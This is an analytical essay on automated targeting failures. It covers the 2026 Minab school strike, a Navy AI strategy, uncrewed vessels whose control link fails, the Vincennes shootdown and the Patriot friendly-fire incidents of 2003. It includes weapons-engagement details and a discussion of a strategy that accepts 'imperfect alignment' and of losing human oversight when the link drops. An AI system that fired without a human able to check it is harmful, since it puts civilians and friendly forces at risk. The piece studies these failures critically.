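On the first day of the war, at least one American missile, reportedly a Tomahawk, hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school shares a block with buildings used by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Those buildings were a lawful military target, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

Reported death tolls differ. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children. Khaama Press' *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026), an Afghan report in Persian, gives 268 children, far more than the other counts.

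In March, officials told the New York Times and the Washington Post (2026) that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible for the attack, probably because of outdated intelligence. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, according to members of Congress, but the command held on to it. There was still no final official account when the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack in July. In September, Khaama Press relayed a Bloomberg report that the internal inquiry had found a series of failures, including old information that still classified the school as a Guards facility. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported in late November that the Pentagon had not released its findings. The account below therefore relies on unnamed officials and reporters' reconstructions.

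According to the Los Angeles Times investigation, an intelligence analyst noticed in 2019 that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Analysts reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. The replacement for the target database is years late.

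According to CNN's sources, senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential Iranian targets was badly out of date, and did so for "expediency" at the start of the war. If so, people had reason to recheck old targets even though the 2019 note never reached them. Connecting the databases would have delivered the note, but it would not have stopped a commander from overriding a warning.

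More time on the day would have helped only if a reviewer had used it to look beyond the old database entry. A new satellite image or a search for the school's name might well have revealed the mistake, and staff had months or years to make such a check. It is not clear whether they carried out the optional vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

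The last check in the targeting sequence was also incomplete. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that an American strike had hit the school. By early July, according to Cohen's sources, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. A US official disputed that this was an omission, saying the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review. Central Command restricted access to the detailed findings, so officers still planning strikes against Iran did not get them.

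AI's role is disputed. The officials who spoke to the New York Times thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officers and others who blame the people who compiled target lists before the war. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Newsweek, however, includes over-reliance on AI among the causes. Public accounts give specific details about the old intelligence and the ignored warnings, but very little evidence that Maven or Claude nominated the school.

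People seem to have created the wrong entry, but Maven may still have contributed by displaying it as a valid target and helping to move it quickly towards a strike. Investigators could use the system's logs to find out whether the school appeared among its recommendations, what the display showed about the age of the intelligence, and how long each reviewer had the entry open. Until the Pentagon publishes these details, there is no good support for claiming either that AI bombed the school or that it had nothing to do with the bombing.

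Software might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts want it to compare every target with public maps automatically and pass mismatches to a person. If it flagged 5 per cent of the first day's 1,000 targets, staff would have 50 cases to examine. At half an hour each, the cases would take 25 hours of work, which a handful of people could finish before an attack. Public maps can be wrong, an enemy could alter them, and the check helps only if commanders act on its warnings. But this use of AI would direct limited staff time to the targets that most need checking.

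### The Navy's strategy and its measure of speed

In July 2026 the US Navy announced a Strategy to Weaponize Data and Artificial Intelligence, signed by Acting Secretary Hung Cao. The US Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) describes a plan to learn from operations faster than an enemy can. At its centre is the "Bits2Effects Cycle", which has five stages. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists them:

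1. Collect data from sensors, weapons and vessels.
2. Move the data to where computers can process it, even over poor connections.
3. Decide how secret the data are and who may see them.
4. Analyse them with AI and trained people.
5. Test and use the result, then feed the lessons back into the cycle.

The strategy measures progress by "Mean Time to Effect", the average time from capturing new data to a concrete change or response. The Aegis updates after the first Red Sea shootdowns, for example, took about five months.

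Each stage waits for the one before, so the slowest matters most. Suppose the five stages take 1, 4, 30, 10 and 45 days. A computer that halves the 10-day analysis saves 5 days, while software that cuts the 30-day secrecy review to 1 day saves 29. Wagner made the same point when discussing the forthcoming strategy with Breaking Defense (2025), referring to people who have to read classification guides before they can share anything. The Navy plans to automate classification by early 2027.

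Mean Time to Effect can improve even when the changes are bad. If engineers send out a faulty identification rule in two days, the average improves, although crews would be safer with the old rule. The measure would be more useful if the Navy also counted how many changes it later had to withdraw.

The strategy also accepts more risk in return for speed. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the strategy adopts the Pentagon's view that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not fully behave as people intend. This view is easy to accept for a program that schedules maintenance, but for one that proposes targets, it depends on whether somebody can still catch the program's mistakes, and the events at Minab give reason to doubt that. The strategy calls for language models and agents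 aboard warships that keep working when communications fail and nobody ashore can check them.

DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026) reports that a new AI War Council, due to be set up by the end of December 2026, will "pre-authorize wartime modifications" to the rules on data sharing, secrecy and the use of AI. Officials will decide in peacetime which safeguards to relax in a war whose details they cannot know, much as a crew chooses doctrine statements in advance.

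Most uses of AI in fleet headquarters, strike planning and uncrewed vessels are still only planned, but a Navy AI program has reportedly cut one submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. The Decoder reports that Georgetown University researchers analysed thousands of procurement requests from China's armed forces and found work on ship tracking, uncrewed vehicles and the detection of targets at sea. These requests are good evidence of what the Chinese military wants and is testing, but they do not establish what a Chinese fleet headquarters uses every day. Admiral Pierre Vandier of NATO has said that members already use AI to follow the tankers Russia uses to evade sanctions, which is an operational naval use, but for surveillance. CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users but does not describe what their navies do with it.

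### Uncrewed vessels and a lost link

A commander may control an uncrewed vessel from a headquarters or from another ship. As with a planned strike, people can make many decisions in advance, but the vessel may encounter something that requires a response within seconds.

In a US Navy test in September 2026, staff made the early decisions by writing a plan that told an uncrewed aircraft what to do and when. They sent the plan to the aircraft and watched it follow the instructions (Ceder, 2026, *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*). For a vessel, the commander would similarly set the patrol area, the route, the use of its radar and the conditions for using any weapons. The commander can change these while the link to the vessel works. If the link fails, the commander can make no decisions beyond those in the last version of the plan.

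An uncrewed vessel may lose its control link because of jamming, radio silence or the loss of the controlling ship. It then needs instructions, such as to continue, wait or return to a meeting point, and must still avoid other ships. These instructions are fairly safe to set in advance.

Losing the communications link is a harder problem when weapons are involved. An armed vessel that needs a person to approve each shot cannot fire once the link fails. If the vessel is instead set to fire unless a person objects, nobody can object after the link is lost, so the human on the loop is now out of the loop even though no one changed a setting. An enemy able to jam the link could therefore stop the first kind of vessel from firing or cut the second off from its supervisor.

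Designers can make an uncrewed vessel that loses its communications link either hold fire automatically or fire only at targets that a person has already selected. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, took the second approach. It barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets after losing communications.

An earlier target selection quickly loses its value at sea. If a commander approves an uncrewed vessel's attack on an enemy ship and the link then fails, a target moving at 20 knots could be anywhere within 20 nautical miles an hour later, an area of about 1,250 square nautical miles. After six hours the area is about 45,000 square nautical miles, and other ships will have entered it. The vessel has to pick out the approved target without human help, so whether it attacks the ship the commander chose depends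 on its software's ability to find that ship again. A fixed target such as a pier does not have this problem, although the use of a building can change, as Minab showed.

Automatic fire in self-defence is also harder to justify when nobody is aboard. It can be worthwhile on a crewed frigate because it saves sailors, but on an uncrewed vessel sailing alone it saves nobody, so even a small risk to an airliner or a friendly jet is hard to accept. The case for it is stronger if the vessel is protecting crewed ships nearby, or if its loss would leave them exposed.

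On 14 October 2026 Cao announced that the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts had deployed with an uncrewed surface vessel, the first time the US Navy had sent one to sea with a carrier strike group. The Navy has not named the vessel or disclosed what it carries, according to Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*. Cao's remark, "Imagine having more guns out there", suggests a plan to arm such vessels but does not show that this one is armed. There is also no public account of what the vessel would do if it lost contact.

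Progress towards the planned mix of crewed and uncrewed ships has been slow. In June 2026 the US Government Accountability Office released a public version of a 2025 report, which warned that the Navy might fail to meet the fleet's urgent needs unless its leaders acted quickly (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*). Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, has pointed out that drones proven in Ukraine would have to cross 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. A vessel crossing that distance is likely to be out of contact for some of the time, even without enemy interference.

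If the ship controlling an uncrewed vessel sinks, another ship can take over only if it has the right equipment and codes. Its commander also needs to know which targets the previous commander approved and which weapons the vessel has already fired, and some of that information may have been lost with the first ship. A cautious procedure would cancel all earlier permissions when control is transferred and require the new commander to approve each target again, but the vessel would be unable to attack in the meantime.

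## USS Vincennes, 1988: a crew that misread correct data

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force shared with the airlines. About seven minutes later Captain Will Rogers fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

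The fullest account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team had recordings of the radio warnings and tapes from the ship's computers, which showed the aircraft's position, height and speed and most operators' button presses. But nobody had recorded the internal voice circuit on which the crew discussed the aircraft, so the investigators had to rely on memory for much of what people told each other.

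The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iraq had hit the USS Stark the year before. In April, Iranian fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas during a battle with American ships. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas in late June, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend.

### Seven minutes

The times below are Greenwich Mean Time, three and a half hours behind Iran. The middle column comes from the ship's own data.

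| Time | Distance, height and speed | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 ft | The ship's radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 ft, 303 knots | The crew sends the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft, 334 knots | An operator reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft, 350 knots | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
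| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft, 360 knots | Rogers holds fire and has the crew aim a fire-control radar at the aircraft |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft, 371 knots | Late in this minute, reports of a descent begin |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 miles, about 12,400 ft, 380 knots | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 ft, 385 knots | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft, 383 knots | The first missile hits |

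General Crist, then head of US Central Command, counted seven minutes and five seconds from detection to the decision to fire. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four minutes (Fogarty put it at three minutes 40 seconds). Crist thought Rogers had less than one minute to decide. By then the aircraft was covering a nautical mile every nine or ten seconds. Rogers wanted to fire before it came much closer than 10 miles, because his defences became less effective inside that distance. Iran's Maverick missiles could hit a ship from 13 miles away.

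Rogers was also directing a gun battle. At 06:50 one of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre. He considered the boats the more immediate danger and kept his own display on them.

The Vincennes had helped create this pressure. The U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study* argues that Rogers had chased gunboats that were not attacking him. According to its chronology, headquarters gave him permission to fire at 06:41, the boats turned towards his ship at 06:42, and he opened fire at 06:43, four minutes before the airliner appeared. Fogarty accepted Rogers's view that the boats had been closing on him. But the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, and Cox (2018) adds in *The Fog of War* that the admiral who gave permission to fire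 did not know this.

### How one reply became an F-14

American ships in the Gulf had orders to mark every track that originated in Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy". An operator gave the aircraft this label as it crossed the coast. The ship's automatic identification rule did not apply, because it covered only aircraft flying faster than 1,150 knots.

The identification supervisor then selected the aircraft's symbol and queried its transponder. The supervisor left the symbol selected for almost 90 seconds without moving the console's range gate by hand, so the gate stayed near the airfield while the airliner flew roughly six miles towards the ship. The console then displayed a Mode II (military) reply with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

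Investigators thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. Such an aircraft would normally have been below the ship's horizon, but radio waves were travelling unusually far that day. Nobody has confirmed the source. The airliner almost certainly did not send the reply, since Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment. The ship's main computer, which attached each reply to a numbered track, recorded only a civil code from Flight 655 throughout the flight. The supervisor therefore had a military reply on one console that was not linked to a particular track, and a civil reply in the data for Flight 655's track.

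The supervisor announced a possible F-14 on the internal circuit. Another operator put the label "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screens. The crew repeated the identification to an aircraft carrier and to the regional headquarters in Bahrain, where staff could not check it because their data link was not working. Several people also believed that the ship's signals-intelligence team had reported an F-14. The team denied this, although Fogarty thought the team probably had. Within about a minute, people were hearing the same identification from several sources, most of which were repeating one reply on one console. The first thing Rogers's adviser told him was that an F-14 was approaching, so Rogers never had a chance to consider the aircraft without that label.

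At about 06:51, one officer jumped up and correctly told Rogers and the adviser that the aircraft was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. Nobody else questioned the F-14 label, according to Admiral Crowe, who reviewed the report after Crist.

The aircraft's departure time was less useful evidence than it seemed, because it matched neither the airliner's schedule nor the recent fighter patrols well. Flight 655 was due to leave at 06:20 and left 27 minutes late. According to Cox, a sailor who checked the timetable found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark and Dubai was in another time zone. On each of the two previous days, an Iranian F-14 had begun a patrol from the same airfield at about 07:00, so the aircraft was also about 13 minutes early for a fighter.

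The aircraft's silence was consistent with both an attacker and an airliner. An attacker would probably have ignored the warnings, and the Navy had told crews arriving in the Gulf that airliners would not answer on the military distress frequency. The pilot was probably not listening to the civil distress frequency either, because he was climbing after takeoff and talking to air traffic control. Rogers still listed the silence among his reasons for firing.

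### A climb reported as a descent

Flight 655 climbed continuously until the missiles hit it. At about 06:53:45 the tactical information coordinator, who helped manage the air picture, began telling everyone on the voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, although the coordinator's own console showed it climbing. Three other people supported the report, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

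The large screens could not show altitude. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to select it, read its altitude from a small text display, remember the number and compare it with a later one. Fogarty suggested the coordinator might have confused altitude with distance, or read out distances that listeners took for altitudes.

The figures fit this explanation well. Crist wrote that the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. Anyone who read the distance in miles as the altitude in thousands of feet would get exactly that rate, because 11 miles would become 11,000 feet and 10 miles would become 10,000. The coordinator later remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but the computer had recorded 12,950 feet.

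The reports reached Rogers through his senior air-defence adviser. Crist found that in the last minute and 40 seconds the adviser told Rogers, as a fact, that the aircraft had left its route and was descending rapidly towards the ship. A quick look at the console in front of the adviser would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", and called them reliable colleagues.

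Rogers had created the adviser's position for operations in the Gulf and put his best air-defence officer in it. That left a less experienced officer as anti-air warfare coordinator, the person who would normally have checked such reports. The tapes recorded the computer repeatedly prompting the coordinator to select a weapon, and the coordinator repeatedly pressing other buttons. Meanwhile a missile operator pressed a request button more than 20 times without getting the necessary authorisation. The coordinator finally selected the missile three seconds after Rogers had turned his key. The adviser was busy too, reporting both the air and surface battles to headquarters by radio, a job Rogers had also assigned.

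### Scenario fulfilment

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why so many people remembered things that the tapes contradicted. They proposed "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who is already convinced of what is happening may unknowingly reject information that does not fit and misperceive the rest. On this account, the coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking and so perceived it as diving, as an attacking aircraft would.

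Much of the evidence is consistent with this. The coordinator was certain the aircraft was an F-14, used every gap on the circuit to keep the captain's attention on it, and was reportedly yelling by the end. The altitude errors also made the aircraft look more threatening, whereas random errors should sometimes have made it look safer.

The timing is harder to explain. The crew had been calling the aircraft an F-14 since 06:50 but kept reading its height correctly for more than three minutes. In the recorded warnings, an operator addressed an "Iranian fighter" at 7,000 feet and, a minute later, at 9,000 feet, and both heights matched the computer's figures. If firmly believing the aircraft was an F-14 was enough to distort what people saw, the distortion should have started earlier. Stress that grew as the moment of firing approached could explain the delay. But the theory can explain almost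 any error that makes a contact look hostile. The two medical officers also arrived only after the hearings had closed.

The theory is more convincing when combined with Fogarty's simpler one. People often misread numbers, but they usually notice when the result makes no sense. But someone expecting an attack would have had less reason to question a descent.

### The reused track number

After interviewing Rogers, Dotterway (1992) set out another explanation in the Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. In this account, some of the reports of a descent were accurate but described a different aircraft.

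Ships on a data link take their track numbers from separate blocks, so that two aircraft do not end up with the same number. According to Rogers, the system failed in four steps:

1. The Vincennes gave Flight 655 the number 4474.
2. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and released 4474, without alerting the operators.
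3. The British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and sent 4474 as the number of an American attack jet over the Gulf of Oman.
4. When Flight 655 was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol, and replied that the aircraft was descending at 459 knots.

The Department of Defense data confirm the first three steps. The fourth depends on Rogers's memory, but the tapes show that one operator looked up 4474 at 06:52 and saw an aircraft at 11,900 feet flying at 448 knots. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because two members of the crew remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots, and Flight 655 never flew faster than 385.

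But the look-up lasted five seconds, hardly long enough to notice a descent, and the readout showed the jet 110 miles away. The computer dropped track 4474 forty seconds later, by about 06:53:44 at the latest and probably well before. The number was therefore most likely gone when the main reports of a descent began. The coordinator who made those reports recalled that the number changed to 4131 when the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. At 06:54 the operator sending radio warnings was still reading out the airliner's correct course and speed.

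None of this rules out a second look-up, because the tapes did not record what Rogers, his adviser or the tactical action officer did at their own consoles. Fogarty rejected the idea that track numbers were mixed up, but only because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That reason does not address the reuse of 4474.

Dotterway also tried to test the idea statistically, using 18 heights that 12 crew members had remembered. Dotterway removed seven that were close to the recorded heights and two that seemed out of place, found that the other nine fell along a descending line, and concluded that they described a second aircraft. This is weak evidence, because removing the accurate memories makes the remaining ones look like another aircraft whatever caused the errors. One of the remaining heights came from an operator whose console did not display height at all. Several others were close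 to 7,800 feet, and Fogarty's team found that one such memory matched the height of the falling airliner 33 seconds after the missile hit.

The system reused the number without warning, which was dangerous, and looking up the wrong aircraft may have produced a false report of speed or height. That error probably did not cause the repeated reports in the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Cox, the director of the Navy's history office, presents Rogers's question and the mistaken answer as established fact, which goes further than the evidence supports.

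### What the crew of the Sides saw

The Sides had much less capable equipment but received the Vincennes's data over the link. Its captain, David Carlson, told the U.S. Naval Institute that he had judged the aircraft not to be a threat because it was climbing, slow, and sending out no radar signals. He also knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship.

Carlson nevertheless believed it was an F-14. Cox writes that Carlson took it for an airliner, but Carlson's own account and his testimony to Fogarty do not support this. Some of his sailors did recognise an airliner, because they had read a civil code in the 6700 range and connected it with a regular Iranian flight. One recalled that two of them had told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson found out only after the missiles had hit.

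Carlson's decision was easier than Rogers's. The aircraft was flying straight towards the Vincennes but would pass the Sides at a distance, and the Sides was not in a gun battle. Carlson was also a critic of Rogers and gave the interview some years later. But his main reasons match what he told investigators in 1988, and they show that the available data could lead an experienced captain to hold fire even if he accepted the wrong label.

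When Rogers announced that he would shoot, Carlson doubted his own reading. Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team, and Carlson thought, "He must know something I don't know." Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among the reasons the admiral in Bahrain agreed to the engagement. Both men gave weight to the system's reputation, but the F-14 identification had come from a person who misinterpreted a separate console.

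### Did the false descent matter?

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about the importance of the adviser's last report, of a rapid descent towards the ship. Crist wrote that it "may have been pivotal", but Crowe doubted that this one piece of information would have settled the matter. An aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, and Rogers would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was closing on him and not answering. Crowe also thought the F-14 label made little difference, since the crew would have treated an "assumed enemy" in much the same way.

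Rogers testified that the descent was one piece of information among many, but his behaviour gives some support to Crist. He had told headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles, then did not because his crew had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. Having waited for that reason, he might have waited again if his adviser had told him that the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty, too, called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and wrote that if Rogers had relied only on his combat system, he "might not have engaged". Crist's view therefore seems more convincing, though nobody can know what Rogers would have done.

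Crowe's point about the label implies that if "assumed enemy" was enough to get an aircraft shot down, the order to apply it to every flight from Iran was a major cause of the shootdown. Crist said he would have that order corrected.

Both reviewers agreed that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he received. Crist had censured one officer, but Crowe recommended cancelling the censure and the Secretary of Defense withdrew it, according to Department of Defense memoranda. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had started the surface fight and let an airliner fly into it.

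### Machine, display or team?

Aegis supplied accurate data but could not identify types of aircraft, so it never identified this one as an airliner, although people sometimes say that it did and that the crew ignored it. The data showed a climbing aircraft with a civil code, flying at about 380 knots inside an air corridor. Airbuses normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots, while Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400. If the crew had read the data correctly, Rogers would have had good reasons for doubt but still would not have known what the aircraft was.

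There is little evidence that anyone distrusted the machine, and no one testified to seeing the aircraft's altitude rising and rejecting the reading. The adviser did not look at the altitude, which is a form of under-reliance. The identification supervisor made the opposite mistake and accepted a console's output without checking it against the track's own data, a clear case of automation bias. Both errors contributed to the accident, so neither term is enough to describe it.

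Poor display design made both mistakes easier and also made the aircraft's route look suspicious. The air corridor was 20 miles wide, but the adviser's screen showed it as a single line. Flight 655 was well inside the corridor, a little over three miles from the centre, but Rogers counted that distance against it because other airliners had flown exactly along the middle.

The false reports went unchallenged mainly because of a failure by the team. The design does not explain it, since several consoles displayed the correct height. Rogers relied on his adviser, who relied on the coordinator, and the officer who should have provided a second opinion was struggling with the controls. So many people were using the internal voice circuit that its quality became poor, and the crew had to keep switching to another. As a result, one person loudly reporting the wrong height could influence the captain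 more than the ship's radar did.

### The changes recommended

Department of Defense investigators recommended that the Navy consider redesigning the large screens to show altitude. They also asked for a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to mark a contact as "ascending" or "descending" and to group the most important data so that a captain would not have to look back and forth between displays.

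A gate that followed the aircraft would have removed the most likely cause of the false military reply. Showing altitude on the large screens would have let anyone in the room contradict the coordinator, but it would have helped Rogers directly only if he had turned his attention from the boats. The recommendations did not include an alert for changed track numbers, though such an alert would have been a sensible precaution whether or not Rogers's explanation was right.

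Other recommendations concerned people. Fogarty wanted a stronger anti-air warfare coordinator on the Vincennes and an adviser who did not also have to work the radio. Crowe wanted one of those two officers to confirm any report that changed the situation just as the captain was about to fire. Fogarty also called for research on stress in combat information centres, and the Navy later paid for a programme of experiments on decision-making.

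He also proposed that some target drones in missile exercises fly like airliners and send civil codes, so that crews could practise holding fire. In an exercise that May, shortly before entering the Gulf, the Vincennes's crew had picked out attackers from other air traffic. They had done so mainly with Mode IV, a secure IFF mode for friendly military aircraft, which could not help them tell an Iranian airliner from an Iranian fighter.

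## Friendly aircraft taken for missiles: Patriot in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data, but in Iraq in 2003, soldiers operating the US Army's Patriot air-defence system were given wrong information. Twice their computer labelled a friendly jet as a missile, and a Patriot interceptor shot the jet down.

Patriot is land-based but resembles Aegis in many ways. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its computer classifies them, and its interceptors fly to a predicted meeting point. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threats and a person engages them, as with Auto SM on an Aegis ship. In automatic mode, the computer fires unless a person stops it, as with Auto-Special.

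John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, traced much of its software to Safeguard, an earlier system for destroying nuclear missiles in the upper atmosphere. Almost anything Safeguard's radar detected there would have been hostile, and one missed warhead could have killed millions, so it made sense for the software to favour firing. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft, but its software still favoured firing. According to Breaking Defense, which summarises Hawley's work, neither Army leaders nor Patriot operators understood this in 2003.

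### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that follows radar signals back to their source. The Patriot crew believed it was heading for their battery.

A Royal Air Force board of inquiry partly blamed the classification criteria, which were generic rather than based on the weapons Iraq was likely to use. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary, the board called for much tighter criteria. Tighter criteria can let a real missile through, as the lower height limit could in the earlier Aegis example, but here they would mostly have excluded missiles that nobody expected Iraq to fire.

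The Tornado's IFF transponder should have prevented the mistake. It probably lost power, and FlightGlobal reports that it appeared to the crew to be working normally. A real missile would not have answered an IFF query either, so the lack of a reply was consistent with the computer's label.

The Patriot crew had little other information. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. Some accounts call the battery "autonomous" because it was working apart from its headquarters. The term does not indicate whether the computer could fire by itself.

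Accounts differ on whether a person approved this shot. Breaking Defense writes that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time and fired unless a person overrode them. But the British board wrote that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" (American Forces Press Service, 2004). Kahn and colleagues add that in some of the 2003 incidents, a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. The official inquiries are the better evidence, so a person probably did approve it.

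A jet at 250 m/s covers 15 km in a minute, far enough for its path to show whether it is diving at a radar or flying past. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A crew that followed this training would approve the shot because the computer had labelled the target a missile, so the approval step gave the Tornado very little protection.

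Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, found no negligence and disciplined nobody. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause, and listed the broad criteria and weak rules of engagement as well as the transponder. The British explanation is more convincing, because transponders sometimes fail and an air-defence system working among friendly aircraft has to allow for that.

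### The F/A-18 and the bombed radar

In April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the computer had reported a ballistic missile.

The Army had taken its Patriots off automatic fire after one shot down the Tornado. In Hawley's account, crews put the launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic engagement mode so that they would keep tracking threats. When a sensor glitch produced what looked like an incoming Scud missile, the battalion's tactical director ordered, "bring your launchers to ready." The director meant that crews should prepare to fire, but the order reconnected the launchers to a computer that was still in automatic mode, which then fired.

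A 2019 CNA study, quoted by Brookings, gives a different account of the launch, in which the computer recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him".

The two accounts disagree about whether anyone approved the shot. If Hawley is right, standby was the only thing preventing a launch, and an officer removed it without realising this. If CNA is right, the operator gave the approval that the new policy required but did not check the target. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would have prohibited the launch Hawley describes but not the one CNA describes.

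Neither account establishes how many seconds the crew had. In its 2002 guidance, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, the Army warned that the time for decisions about ballistic missiles was "very limited". A jet flies far more slowly than a falling ballistic missile, but a quick check of the track's speed might not have helped, because the glitch could also have produced a false speed. Another radar would have provided a better check.

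In the other friendly-fire incident, an American fighter pilot bombed the radar of a Patriot battery that had tracked the fighter by mistake (Fox News). Kahn and colleagues write that the battery had been mistaken for an enemy missile system. The pilot, not an automated system, decided to attack. The pilot's fear was reasonable, because a battery that tracks a friendly aircraft by mistake may also fire at it.

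### Two launches in eleven

Breaking Defense reports 11 Patriot launches, two of which shot down friendly aircraft. The other nine fit the findings of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The board judged that Patriot had apparently shot down nine Iraqi missiles, and called its performance a "substantial success".

Two in 11 is 18 per cent, but with so few cases, a standard statistical estimate puts the underlying rate anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. The risk per friendly flight was much smaller. Aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, or roughly 20,000 for each shootdown. That figure is useful to a pilot, but an operator about to approve a shot needs to know how often a "missile" turns out to be a friendly aircraft.

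That second figure depends heavily on the ratio of missiles to friendly aircraft in the sky. In the same 30 days, there were only nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered. If the computer had recognised every real missile and mislabelled one friendly sortie in 10,000 (an invented rate, and many sorties never came near a Patriot radar), it would have reported about 13 missiles. Four of those would have been friendly aircraft, so nearly a third of its missile reports would have been wrong. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, less than 1 per cent of the same computer's missile reports would have been wrong.

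The Army had deployed Patriot expecting heavy missile attacks, in which trusting the computer and firing quickly would have been sensible. But friendly aircraft outnumbered missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so each report of a missile needed much more scrutiny. According to Brookings, the soldiers were not in a position to question the sensor data.

The board attributed the accidents to a chain of failures, "some human and some machine". It criticised Patriot's displays, software and operating procedures as unsuited to the mission. SpaceNews reports that the board also found that Patriot had too much autonomy, that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, and that the Army could not combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes a description of these problems as "not exactly a surprise". The board was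 puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix them.

### What the Army changed

The Army later required crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles in manual mode. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews could choose either mode but typically used automatic, according to the Army manual that Brookings cites.

This reform would not necessarily have saved either jet. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the later rules still allow automatic fire against both classes. The manual-mode rule protects an aircraft only if the computer classifies it as an aircraft or a cruise missile. Better classification and independent sensor data would therefore have done more to protect these two jets.

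The Army also increased operators' training, but not enough to satisfy Hawley. The earlier training had relied on "rote drills", which teach people to respond quickly to what a display shows but give them little practice in questioning it. Hawley argued that a more automated system needs operators with more expertise, because they must understand it well enough to know when to intervene. Without that expertise, a system that requires human approval is still what Hawley called "a de facto fully automated system".

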